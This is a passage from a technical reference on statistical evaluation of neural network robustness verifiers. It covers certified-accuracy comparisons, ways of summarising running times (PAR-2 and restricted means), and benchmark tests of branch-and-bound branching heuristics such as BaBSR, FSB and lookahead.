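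The same reasoning applies to other networks in the paper. The table below covers two networks that Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and six that they tested on the first 200. The percentages are converted to image counts, and the last two columns show the most one-sided and the most even split that the counts allow.

| Network | Images | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Withstood attack | Most one-sided split (p) | Most even split (p) |
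|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 1,000 | 446 | 463 | 481 | 17–0 (<0.001) | 35–18 (0.03) |
| ConvBig | 1,000 | 483 | 516 | 550 | 33–0 (<0.001) | 67–34 (0.001) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 76 | 93 | 130 | 17–0 (<0.001) | 54–37 (0.09) |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 200 | 107 | 108 | 127 | 1–0 (1.0) | 20–19 (1.0) |
| CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 83 | 88 | 100 | 5–0 (0.06) | 17–12 (0.46) |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 200 | 90 | 92 | 99 | 2–0 (0.50) | 9–7 (0.80) |
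| CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 75 | 83 | 106 | 8–0 (0.008) | 31–23 (0.34) |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 200 | 97 | 101 | 115 | 4–0 (0.13) | 18–14 (0.60) |

Both comparisons on 1,000 images are significant whatever the split. Of the six comparisons on 200 images, four are not significant under any split, and the significance of the other two depends on results that the paper doesn't give. β-CROWN has a net gain of 17 images on both ConvSmall and CNN-B-Adv. This is 1.7 percentage points on ConvSmall and 8.5 on CNN-B-Adv, but the evidence for the gain on CNN-B-Adv could be weaker, because β-CROWN failed to certify many more of the images that withstood the attack there. β-CROWN leads on all eight networks, which is further evidence in its favour, but weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the networks share test images.

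A small p-value makes chance in the choice of images an unlikely explanation for a difference, but the difference could still come from software, hardware or settings. When Müller and colleagues ran β-CROWN on ConvSmall, it certified 462 images, close to the 463 that Wang and colleagues report. But a later version of PRIMA certified 458 images on this network, which reduces β-CROWN's lead to five. Even if β-CROWN certified every image that PRIMA did and five more, the difference would not be significant.

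On CNN-A-Mix, two papers report opposite rankings of PRIMA and β-CROWN. Müller and colleagues tested 100 random images that the network classified correctly. PRIMA certified 57, β-CROWN certified 43, and 69 withstood an attack. These counts allow at most 12 images that only β-CROWN certified, which would leave 26 that only PRIMA certified. Even then the p-value is 0.03, so PRIMA's lead is significant however the two sets of certified images overlap. On the 200 images that Wang and colleagues tested, β-CROWN certified 83 and PRIMA 75. β-CROWN averaged 220 seconds per image in the first test and about 50 in the second, so much of the reversal probably comes from software versions and settings.

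### Provably tighter bounds

A proof can sometimes settle the direction of a difference in certified accuracy before any experiment. Suppose method B always computes a lower bound on the margin at least as high as method A's, and both finish within the time limit. Any input with a positive bound under A then has one under B, so B certifies every input that A does. This means that c, the number of inputs certified only by A, is zero on any sample. If B certifies five inputs that A does not, no significance test is needed to show that B certifies more, and only the size of the gain remains uncertain.

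Wang and colleagues show that β-CROWN gives the same bound as CROWN when its extra parameters are zero, so tuning them cannot worsen the bound if the program keeps the best one it finds. On ConvSmall, CROWN certified 359 of the 1,000 images and β-CROWN certified 104 more. If β-CROWN certified every image that CROWN did, the gain is the share of images that only β-CROWN certified, so the Wilson interval applies to it directly and runs from 8.7 to 12.4 percentage points.

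Li and colleagues rank several families of bounding methods by tightness, but the ranking holds only if the methods use the same intermediate bounds, which are the ranges computed for neurons in earlier layers. A method with a tighter final step can certify fewer images than a looser method if it starts from wider ranges or doesn't finish. Wang and colleagues describe SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, as usually very tight but slow and sometimes unable to converge. On CNN-A-Adv-4, it certified 40.0% of images, while the much looser CROWN certified 41.5%.

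That comparison is not paired either. Wang and colleagues copied the SDP-FO figures from the SDP-FO paper because running the method on a single image takes more than 20 hours. One of those figures is 39.6%, which would be 79.2 images out of 200, so the SDP-FO results must come from a different set of images.

The exception does not help rank branching heuristics. Which of two heuristics finishes first can vary by input, so under a time limit each may certify some inputs that the other does not. Data are therefore needed to determine which has the higher certified accuracy.

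### Multiple comparisons

With a significance threshold of 0.05, up to one in 20 tests of equally good methods gives a false alarm on average. Papers on verifiers usually contain many comparisons, and with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 34%. The nine MN-BaB configurations on two networks allow 72 pairwise comparisons. If all the configurations were equally good, a reader who tested every pair could expect up to 3.6 false alarms.

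The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the eight networks in the table above, the threshold becomes 0.00625, and a split with every image on one side must be at least 9–0 to meet it. β-CROWN's lead on ConvBig meets this threshold under every possible split. Its lead on ConvSmall meets it only if PRIMA certified no more than about eight images that β-CROWN did not. The correction is stricter than necessary when results are closely related, as they are for networks tested on the same images.

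A correction for multiple tests should also count comparisons that the paper doesn't report. If developers publish the best of 20 versions of a branching heuristic, its uncorrected p-value will be too small. They can avoid this problem by running the chosen version once on images they didn't use to choose it.

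## What an average verification time measures

A verifier either certifies an input or doesn't, but its running times can differ by factors of thousands, and when a run reaches the time limit, the time it needed to finish is unknown. Researchers average these times in several ways and often call every result the "average time". In the earlier ten-input example, the verifier solved seven inputs in 0.5 to 8 seconds each and reached the 300-second limit on two. The table below leaves out the misclassified input. Its last column assumes an improved version that solves one of the two undecided inputs in 200 seconds and takes the same time as before on the others.

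| Summary | Original verifier | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over solved inputs | 2.3 s | 27.0 s |
| Mean over inputs that both versions solve | 2.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Mean over all nine, timeouts at 300 s | 68.4 s | 57.3 s |
| PAR-2: mean over all nine, timeouts at 600 s | 135.1 s | 90.7 s |
| Median of all nine | 2 s | 2 s |

The improved version solves one more input and is no slower on any other, yet its mean over solved inputs is almost 12 times as high. The median doesn't change, because it depends only on the middle run and not on how slow the slower half is. If more than half the runs time out, the median is the time limit.

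### Which runs the average includes

Mean times over solved instances can mislead in real experiments too. Davis and colleagues added lookahead, which simulates several splits ahead before choosing one, to the verifier Marabou. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, lookahead raised the number of solved instances from 82 to 94 out of 120, but the mean time over solved instances also rose, from 149.9 to 238.1 seconds. Assuming every unsolved run used its full 1,800 seconds, the mean time over all 120 instances fell from 672 to 577 seconds.

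A weak verifier can look fast for the same reason. On another of their benchmarks, Marabou's own branching heuristic had the lowest average time, 0.5 seconds, but solved only 19 of 235 instances. BaBSR with lookahead averaged 3.7 seconds and solved 47.

Averaging only over instances that all the verifiers solve means each average covers the same instances, but it drops those on which the verifiers differ most. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU neurons that König and colleagues tested, all three GPU verifiers solved only 1,048 of the 2,364 solved instances. They solved all 1,048 by finding counterexamples, so a mean over these instances would include no proofs of robustness. There was no CIFAR-10 instance that all five CPU verifiers in the study solved.

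König and colleagues instead averaged over all instances that at least one verifier solved, and counted each failure as the full 3,600 seconds, whether the verifier crashed or timed out. BaDNB, one of the GPU verifiers, averaged 1,760 seconds on digit networks but about 25 seconds on the instances it solved. Its 1,120 failures account for about 1,747 of the 1,760 seconds. König and colleagues attribute these failures to unsupported network structures and other technical problems.

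Early failures are common elsewhere as well. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that more than half of inconclusive results came near the 900-second time limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds. Papers should therefore report errors separately from timeouts.

### Heavy tails and censored times

Branch-and-bound produces very uneven running times because each extra level of splitting can double the work. Suppose eleven instances need 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 levels, and each level doubles the time, from 1 second to 1,024. The median is 32 seconds but the mean is 186, and the slowest instance takes half the total time. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. According to *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021), running times for combinatorial problems are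 often skewed in this way.

A few timeouts can determine which verifier has the lower mean time. With a limit of 360 seconds, one extra timeout adds up to 3.6 seconds to a mean over 100 inputs. Halving the time on 90 inputs that take 4 seconds each would lower the mean by only 1.8 seconds.

Sampling error is also large. If 10% of inputs time out at 360 seconds and the rest take 2 seconds, the mean is 37.8 seconds. An estimate of that mean from a random sample of 100 inputs has a 95% margin of error of about ±21 seconds, because the number of timeouts varies from sample to sample.

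The time limit also hides how long the unfinished runs would have taken. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) calls these running times right-censored, meaning that the limit is only a lower bound on them. The two undecided inputs in the example might need 301 seconds or several years. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) notes that counting these runs at the limit and ignoring them both underestimate the true running time.

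### Predicting which runs will not finish

If most of the computing time goes to runs that time out, stopping those runs early could save much of it. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) tested this idea in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, using 11 image-classification benchmarks with 500 to 980 instances each. They ran three branch-and-bound verifiers, each on the benchmarks it supported: α,β-CROWN on all 11, VeriNet on ten and Oval on six. The time limit was 600 seconds per instance.

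Kaulen and colleagues' method checks each run every 10 seconds. A statistical model predicts whether the run will finish in time, using data such as the current bounds and the number of regions examined so far. If the model predicts a timeout with more than 99% confidence, the method stops the run. They trained the models on four fifths of the instances in each benchmark and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth was used once for testing. They simulated the stopping on recorded runs.

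The method reduced total running time by 64% on average, with reductions ranging from 0 to 96%, and solved nearly as many instances. Among runs that lasted beyond the first check, it identified 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. It did worst on benchmarks with few timeouts, where the models had few examples to learn from. On the Conv Small network, α,β-CROWN lost 10 of its 979 solved instances with the method.

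The results also show that the longest runs can take up nearly all of the total time. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark named after Marabou, α,β-CROWN spent 51.73 GPU-hours on 500 instances and solved 193. If the other 307 runs each took 600 seconds, they used about 99% of that time. At most 15 of the solved instances needed more than 10 seconds.

With early stopping, α,β-CROWN solved one instance fewer, and the total time for this benchmark fell to 2.47 hours. The average time per instance fell from 372 to 18 seconds, although α,β-CROWN did not solve any instance sooner. An average of actual running times can improve greatly just because a verifier stops earlier on instances it does not solve. PAR-2 would have risen slightly, from about 741 to 743 seconds, because it counts an unsolved instance as 1,200 seconds however early the run stops.

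### PAR-2 and restricted mean time

PAR-2 stands for penalised average runtime with a factor of two. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in a contest for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. A solver received one point per second on each instance it solved and 10,000 points on each instance it failed to solve within 5,000 seconds. The solver with the lowest score won. Other researchers use larger penalties, such as the factor of ten in *Run2Survive* (2020).

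The penalty for timeouts is a convention, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Suppose verifier A solves 50 of 100 instances in 1 second each, and verifier B solves 51 in 10 seconds each, with a limit of 300 seconds. If timeouts count as 300 seconds, A has the lower average, 150.5 seconds against 152.1. Under PAR-2, which counts them as 600 seconds, B has the lower average, 299.1 seconds against 300.5.

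PAR-2 scores also depend on the time limit. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses a limit of 600 seconds on its own benchmark and 360 seconds on others, so a timeout would count as 1,200 seconds in a PAR-2 score on the first and 720 seconds on the others.

A contest can also rank solvers without a penalty. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, does this in the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle a related kind of logical problem. It ranks solvers by the number of instances they solve and uses total time only to break ties.

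Medical statisticians have a measure for censored data that needs no penalty, the restricted mean. *auton-survival* (2022), which presents a software package for such data, defines it as

E[min(T, τ)],

where T is the time until an event and τ is a chosen cut-off. For a verifier, this is the average time a user would wait for a result if they always gave up after τ seconds. When every unsolved run lasts until the limit, the restricted mean at the limit is the ordinary mean with timeouts counted at the limit, which is 68.4 seconds in the ten-input example. This figure is too low as an estimate of the time needed to finish every input, but it is a correct estimate of the restricted mean. *Restricted mean survival times for comparing grouped survival data* (2024) notes that, unlike the ordinary mean, the restricted mean can still be estimated from censored data.

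Researchers can also choose a shorter cut-off to compare experiments that used different limits. With τ = 10 seconds, the restricted mean in the example is 4.0 seconds. However, the limit affects how some verifiers divide their running time. Kaulen and colleagues report that, on two digit networks, α,β-CROWN spent the first 40% of its time budget tightening bounds with an exact solver. Cutting off recorded 600-second runs at 100 seconds would therefore not show how it would perform with a 100-second limit.

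When runs stop at different times, the restricted mean is harder to compute. *Too much information* (2022) applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for censored medical data, to the running times of SAT solvers. The estimator assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how much longer it would have taken. This is reasonable when a run reaches a preset limit but doubtful when it runs out of memory, since hard instances tend to need more memory.

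### Ratios of times on the same instance

Means in seconds depend mostly on the slowest instances. To give every instance equal weight, researchers can divide verifier A's time by verifier B's on each instance and average the ratios on a log scale:

exp[(1/n) Σ ln(t_A / t_B)].

When two verifiers are compared by the geometric mean of their time ratios on each instance, taking twice as long on one instance and half as long on another cancels out. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports the speedup on individual problems as well as the average time.

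The geometric mean of time ratios weights all instances equally, which can give too much influence to instances that hardly matter in practice. Davis and colleagues give the times for one easy and one hard instance. Lookahead increased the time on the easy instance from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds and reduced the time on the hard one from 537.62 to 66.14 seconds. The mean time falls from 269 to 34 seconds, but the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.18, which makes lookahead appear to take 18% more time. A common remedy is to add a constant to every time before dividing. Adding one second changes the geometric mean to 0.60, which makes lookahead appear to take 40% less time.

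Timeouts are a problem for ratios too. If one verifier needs 30 seconds and the other times out at 300, the true ratio is at least 10. If both time out, the ratio could be anything.

Two programs can perform very differently on individual instances even when the geometric mean of their performance ratios is near 1. Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, describe three commercial optimisation programs that had nearly equal geometric means on a standard benchmark but differed by factors of up to 1,500 on individual instances.

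### Bootstrap intervals

The usual formula for the standard error of a mean works poorly with small samples and heavy tails. The bootstrap is a common alternative. To compare two verifiers on 100 inputs, a researcher draws 100 inputs at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference in average time. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Each draw must keep both verifiers' times for an input together to preserve the pairing. If several instances share an image, the researcher should draw images instead of instances.

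The bootstrap also works for PAR-2, restricted means and ratios, but it can't account for long runs missing from the sample. If none of 100 inputs timed out, no resample will contain a timeout. The Wilson interval for zero timeouts in 100 runs goes up to 3.7%, and with a limit of 360 seconds, timeouts at that rate would add as much as 13 seconds to the mean.

### Cactus plots

A cactus plot shows a verifier's running times as a curve instead of one number. Researchers sort the solved instances from fastest to slowest, then plot the number solved on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical. Some plot the time of each instance, while *SMT-Solving Induction Proofs of Inequalities* (2023) plots the running total. In the ten-input example, the running totals are 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 16 seconds, and the curve ends at seven instances because timeouts have no points.

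*A Generic Information Extraction System for String Constraints* (2022) explains that curves are better when they extend further right and stay lower. Some researchers swap the axes, so higher and further left is better. König and colleagues do this, and some of their curves cross. On digit networks, MN-BaB solved more instances than β-CROWN within short times, but β-CROWN solved more by the end, so the better verifier depends on the time limit.

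Researchers sort each verifier's times separately, so the tenth point on one curve and the tenth on another can belong to different instances. If verifier A solves three instances in 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and verifier B solves three other instances in the same times, their curves are identical.

Other displays keep the verifiers' results paired by instance. König and colleagues also plot each instance as a point, with one verifier's time on each axis. Zhang and colleagues include a table that counts the instances one verifier solved and another did not, for every pair of verifiers. McNemar's test is calculated from these counts.

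### Start-up time and hardware

On easy instances, a verifier may spend most of its time starting up. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. On each of the first 15 instances, the verifier α,β-CROWN took close to 8 seconds, NeuralSAT about 18, and nnenum between 1.3 and 2.0. Times that vary so little probably consist mostly of fixed overhead, which is why the competition corrects for it.

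Fixed overhead also makes real differences in search time look smaller. If start-up takes 8 seconds and a better heuristic cuts the search from 2 seconds to 1, the measured time falls only from 10 seconds to 9. The same verifier has a lower average time if a researcher starts the program once for all inputs instead of once per input.

GPU verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Oval process many regions at once in batches. If the GPU has room for 1,000 regions, bounding 10 may take almost as long as bounding 1,000, so a heuristic that needs far fewer regions may save little time. Batching and fixed costs may explain why, in the test by Li, Song and Li, BaBSR needed about 200 times as many branches as the new heuristic but took only 1.4 times as long.

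Running several inputs in parallel also changes the average. Maher and colleagues distinguish wall-clock time, the time that passes for the user, from CPU time, which measures the processor's work. Suppose a machine with 32 cores has to check 32 inputs. With one input per core, each takes 64 seconds of wall-clock time, and all finish after 64 seconds. If all 32 cores work on one input at a time and each input takes 4 seconds, the average is 16 times lower, but the whole set takes 128 seconds.

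Comparisons between CPU and GPU verifiers also depend on hardware prices. König and colleagues found a 46.9-fold price difference between two cloud machines and cut the GPU verifiers' time limit by that factor, from 3,600 to about 77 seconds. With the shorter limit, β-CROWN lost only two of its 2,247 solved digit instances, and BaDNB lost 115 of its 2,332 solved CIFAR-10 instances.

Running every verifier on the same machine doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues list an eight-core CPU machine with 16 GB of memory for all their experiments and mention no GPU. α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs, so running it without one could explain part of Oliva's large lead over it.

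Times copied from older papers are even harder to compare. *FocusBranch* (2026) introduces a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. For one network, the paper takes a rival method's results from an earlier paper because the method could not be run on the new machine. It counts instances that had needed more than 1,800 seconds as timeouts and omits mean times because the machines differed. Omitting the means was sensible, but the cut-off has the same problem, since an instance that took 1,900 seconds on the old machine might take 1,500 on the new one.

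Rerunning the old programs avoids this problem. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected 24 SAT solvers released between 1992 and 2022, adapted old code to modern compilers, and ran them all on the same hardware with the same 5,000-second limit. Some source code was no longer online, so they had to ask the original developers for copies.

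## Head-to-head tests of branching heuristics

Researchers can avoid most of these hardware and software problems by running two branching heuristics in the same verifier on the same instances. The comparison is then paired, and any difference comes from the choice of neuron if the rest of the verifier stays the same.

Other components can affect the results more than branching does. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, tested several bounding methods with BaBSR on 100 properties of the CIFAR-10 network Base, with a one-hour limit. The number of timeouts fell from 66 with fast, loose bounds to 20 with slower, tighter ones. When they kept the tighter bounds and changed the branching heuristic, the number ranged from 12 to 20.

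The order in which the verifier visits regions also has to stay fixed. The original BaBSR program takes the region with the lowest bound first, while Zhang and colleagues' verifier, Oliva, starts with the regions that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. The order matters little if the property holds, because the verifier must prove the property in every region, but it can greatly change how soon the verifier finds a counterexample.

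### How each heuristic picks a neuron

The most thorough way to choose which neuron to split is to try every unstable one, compute a bound for both halves of each split, and keep the best split. Optimisation researchers call this full strong branching. It is too slow for networks with thousands of neurons, so practical heuristics approximate it.

BaBSR estimates the effect of every split from a single backward pass through the network. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z can range from l to u within the current region, with l below zero and u above it, and let b be the constant term in that sum. The verifier's upper limit on the neuron's output is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This line is farthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is

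h = −ul/(u − l).

The backward pass gives the neuron a weight λ, which is positive if a higher output from the neuron lowers the bound on the margin. The score is

|max(0, λb) − λbu/(u − l) − h·max(0, λ)|.

The first term describes the neuron after the split, when it is either active or inactive, and the other two describe its over-approximation before the split. BaBSR splits the neuron with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold, it uses a backup score, h·max(0, λ), instead.

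In the small network from the beginning of this reference, the output is −a − b + 0.01c, all three neurons range from −4 to 4 before the ReLU, and their constants are zero. The formula's gap h is 2 for each neuron. The weight λ is 1 for a and b, which lower the output, and −0.01 for c, which raises it. The scores are therefore 2, 2 and 0, so BaBSR splits on a or b and avoids the useless split on c.

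FSB starts from nearly the same scores but checks the best candidates before choosing. It replaces max(0, λb) with min(0, λb), which favours neurons whose split improves both halves instead of only one. From each layer, it shortlists the neuron with the highest modified score and the neuron with the highest backup score. It then computes a bound for both halves of each shortlisted split and picks the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound. The Base network has 3,172 ReLU neurons in three layers, so FSB tests at most six splits per branching decision, while full strong branching could test thousands.

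De Palma and colleagues introduced FSB in their paper on Lagrangian decomposition, which presents it as a new heuristic and derives its formulas. Later, Davis and colleagues credited FSB to *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, another 2021 paper led by De Palma, and Li, Song and Li credited it to the β-CROWN paper.

Lookahead tests two splits in a row. For each shortlisted neuron, the verifier simulates the split, chooses another neuron in each half with a cheaper heuristic, and simulates that split as well. Davis and colleagues describe FSB as lookahead with a depth of one. In Marabou, their score counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises m neurons in one half and n in the other, the score is

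mn/(m + n + 1).

The formula rewards balance. Five stabilised neurons in each half give 25/11, or about 2.3, while nine in one half and one in the other give 9/11, or about 0.8. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues score how much the bounds tighten instead. They add the score of the first split, S₀, to a discounted combination of the scores in its two halves:

S₀ + 0.5 × S₁S₂/(S₁ + S₂ + 1).

Simulating splits is slow, so both versions use lookahead only near the top of the search, where a poor split causes the most extra work, and then switch to a faster heuristic.

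The directional relaxation gap, or DRG, looks at the point where the proof comes closest to failing. When a verifier such as α,β-CROWN bounds the margin, it also produces a linear function of the input that lies below the margin throughout the region. The lowest point x* of this function is easy to find. For each input coordinate, it takes the lower limit if the coefficient is positive and the upper limit if the coefficient is negative. If the network really does misclassify x*, the verifier has found a counterexample. Otherwise, DRG computes each unstable neuron's weighted sum z* at x* and gives the neuron the score

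|A| × (height of the upper line at z* − max(0, z*)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise,

where A is the neuron's coefficient in the bound on the margin. Li, Song and Li ignore neurons with a positive coefficient because their bounds depend on the lower line, which α,β-CROWN can already tighten by adjusting its slope. Only a split can tighten the upper line.

DRG's score is close to BaBSR's backup score. Both multiply a weight by the gap between the upper line and the ReLU, but BaBSR uses the largest gap and DRG uses the gap at x*. Li, Song and Li illustrate their idea with two neurons of equal weight. One ranges from −2 to 18 and has a gap of 1.0 at x*, while the other ranges from −4 to 4 and has a gap of 2.0. A heuristic that splits the neuron with the widest range would pick the first, but DRG picks the second. BaBSR would also pick the second if the constants were zero, since its scores would be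 1.8 and 2.0. The two heuristics would disagree if x* put the second neuron at 4, because the upper line touches the ReLU there and DRG would give that neuron a score of zero.

### The first tests and the OVAL set

Bunel and colleagues developed BaBSR because splitting on input coordinates worked poorly for large convolutional networks. They report that it chose neurons much more successfully than the rules in two older verifiers, Reluplex and Neurify.

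In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. This network represents the one being verified as a graph and scores each neuron. If the chosen split improves the bound too little, the verifier uses a fast heuristic instead. An online version also updates the graph network during a proof whenever the heuristic does better.

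To test their heuristic, Lu and Kumar trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers: Base, Wide, which has more neurons per layer, and Deep, which has more layers. For each image, they picked a random wrong class and had the verifier try to prove that the network would not predict that class. To choose perturbation radii, they ran BaBSR at different radii and kept only those at which it proved the property or timed out. The test therefore mostly measures how fast a heuristic reaches proofs rather than counterexamples.

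Using BaBSR to choose the radii biases the comparison against BaBSR. BaBSR can run for a long time because a property is hard or because it happened to choose poor splits, and the search for difficult radii selects for both kinds of case. Another heuristic is tested on the same hard properties but won't necessarily make the same poor splits.

On the 426 Base properties that Lu and Kumar classed as hard, BaBSR averaged 3,128 seconds and timed out on 41%, while the learned heuristic averaged 1,577 seconds and timed out on 22%. The choice of radii probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the learned heuristic also halved the average time on 467 easy properties, which BaBSR had finished within 800 seconds.

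Selection affects the number of solved properties in the opposite direction. The Wide and Deep test sets contained only properties that BaBSR had solved when Lu and Kumar chose the radii, so BaBSR solved all of them within the two-hour limit. The learned heuristic timed out on 12.7% of those in Wide and 4.8% of those in Deep. Despite its timeouts, it had a lower average time than BaBSR on Wide, 2,368 seconds against 4,137.

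These tests changed only the branching heuristic. They support the claim that learned branching can be faster than BaBSR on networks like these, though the size of the gain depends partly on how Lu and Kumar chose the radii.

### FSB against BaBSR and the learned heuristic

De Palma and colleagues took 100 properties for each of the three networks from Lu and Kumar's collection and named the benchmark OVAL. They used the same bounding method, GPU and one-hour limit for every heuristic. They also tested the modified BaBSR score without FSB's shortlist, which separates the effects of FSB's two changes.

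| Heuristic | Base: mean time (timeouts) | Wide: mean time (timeouts) | Deep: mean time (timeouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s (20) | 524 s (11) | 234 s (4) |
| BaBSR with the modified score | 704 s (17) | 300 s (6) | 256 s (4) |
| Learned heuristic | 634 s (14) | 275 s (6) | 88 s (1) |
| FSB | 546 s (12) | 247 s (6) | 32 s (0) |

The modified score alone produced about four fifths of FSB's gain in mean time on Wide and two fifths on Base. On Deep, it increased the time even though it reduced the average number of regions from 15,443 to 13,573. De Palma and colleagues explain that it tended to split neurons in earlier layers, which made the verifier recompute more intermediate bounds.

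Across the three networks, BaBSR timed out on 35 of the 300 properties and FSB on 18. Even if no property timed out with both, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that FSB solves more of these properties, although Lu and Kumar chose the radii using BaBSR.

FSB's lead over the learned heuristic is much less certain. FSB had only three fewer timeouts in total, which gives a p-value of at least 0.25. On Base, it had two fewer, but even a small technical change affected its count, which was 12 in this test and 11 in another that left out an extra check for empty regions. Timeouts also explain much of the difference in mean time. On Deep, the learned heuristic's single timeout accounts for 36 seconds of the 56-second difference.

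De Palma and colleagues also left out the learned heuristic's online updates because they considered the benefit modest. In Lu and Kumar's tests, these updates cut the average time by 4% to 23%. FSB's lead in mean time was 14% on Base and 10% on Wide, so the updates might have removed it on those two networks. Even if the two heuristics are equally fast, FSB has the practical advantage of needing no training.

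Later tests with faster bounding methods also favour FSB over BaBSR on Base, but with smaller differences. Wang and colleagues counted six timeouts for BaBSR and three for FSB, and Li, Song and Li counted five and three. On Deep, De Palma and colleagues found FSB seven times as fast as BaBSR by mean time, but Li, Song and Li later measured means of 10.3 seconds for FSB and 9.8 for BaBSR. Better bounds had made most Deep properties so easy that choosing better splits could save little time.

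*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a branching heuristic for cases in which a user has many related questions about one network. The method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, starts from examples of branching decisions and then improves by trial and error. Swisa and Katz report substantially lower average times and fewer iterations than with modern heuristics. This result applies to further questions about the same network and does not show that the heuristic would work well on other networks.

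### Lookahead in α,β-CROWN

Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB, the heuristic they call the state of the art in α,β-CROWN. For each instance, the verifier first ran an attack, then tried a quick proof without branching, and then started branch-and-bound. The lookahead runs used lookahead for the first five rounds of branching and FSB for the rest. The control runs used FSB throughout, with the same hardware and time limits (200 to 450 seconds).

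In the table below, the times are means over solved instances that needed branching. The last column is recalculated from these times.

| Network | Instances | Solved with FSB | Solved with lookahead | Time with FSB | Time with lookahead | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 112 | 112 | 23.34 s | 19.58 s | 16.1% |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 72 | 59 | 60 | 69.51 s | 64.27 s | 7.5% |
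| CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 83 | 83 | 19.10 s | 15.08 s | 21.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 93 | 93 | 19.77 s | 16.54 s | 16.3% |
| CNN-A-Adv (MNIST) | 200 | 141 | 141 | 14.77 s | 11.53 s | 21.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 129 | 130 | 26.11 s | 22.74 s | 12.9% |
| Total | 1,072 | 617 | 619 | | | |

The paper's speedup column does not match the times printed in its rows. For CIFAR10-ResNet, for example, it gives 24.3%, but the times imply 7.5%. Three of the values would be correct in other rows, so the column is probably out of order. The other two mismatched values, 24.3% and 15.4%, could belong to CIFAR10-ResNet and TinyImageNet if Davis and colleagues calculated them only over instances that both heuristics solved. Lookahead solved one extra instance on each of these networks, which would raise its mean time if that instance was slow.

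The number of solved instances is almost no evidence that lookahead is better than FSB. Lookahead solved two instances that FSB did not, and a 2–0 split has a p-value of 0.5. Each heuristic solved 83 instances on CNN-A-Mix and 93 on CNN-B-Adv, as many as Wang and colleagues certified with β-CROWN in 2021.

The times are better evidence. Lookahead had the lower mean time on all six networks, which gives a p-value of 0.031 in a sign test that treats the networks as independent. However, Davis and colleagues write that they tested seven networks, but their tables list six. If there was a seventh and FSB was faster on it, the p-value would be 0.125.

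The advantage probably doesn't depend on the choice of five lookahead rounds. Davis and colleagues also tried one and ten rounds. All three settings solved the same number of instances, and each had a lower mean time than FSB on every network. The time comparison assumes that the times for CIFAR100 and CIFAR10-ResNet are swapped in their table of settings, as they appear to be.

These results support a modest speedup over FSB in α,β-CROWN, but they don't show which part of lookahead produces it. Lookahead differs from FSB in its shortlist and scoring formula as well as its depth. Testing lookahead at a depth of one, with its shortlist and formula unchanged, would show how much the second simulated split contributes. Branch counts would also help explain the speedup, because the saving is only about 3 to 4 seconds on five of the six networks and might come partly from lower overhead.

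### Lookahead in Marabou

Davis and colleagues also tested lookahead in Marabou, which runs on CPUs and uses a different method to check each region. They added it to BaBSR and to pseudo-impact, Marabou's own heuristic, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the constraint violations in the current candidate solution. They used lookahead to choose the splits in the top five levels of the search and set a 30-minute time limit.

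| Benchmark | Instances | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

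The abstract's figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from NAP, a benchmark about patterns of neuron activity, where lookahead raised BaBSR's count from 30 to 47. Over all six benchmarks, lookahead increased the number of solved instances by 3.0% with BaBSR and by 2.3% with pseudo-impact. With either heuristic, it solved more instances on four benchmarks, fewer on one, and the same number on one. The choice between BaBSR and pseudo-impact often mattered more than adding lookahead. BaBSR solved 53 more instances than pseudo-impact on the smallest MNIST network and 35 fewer on the next.

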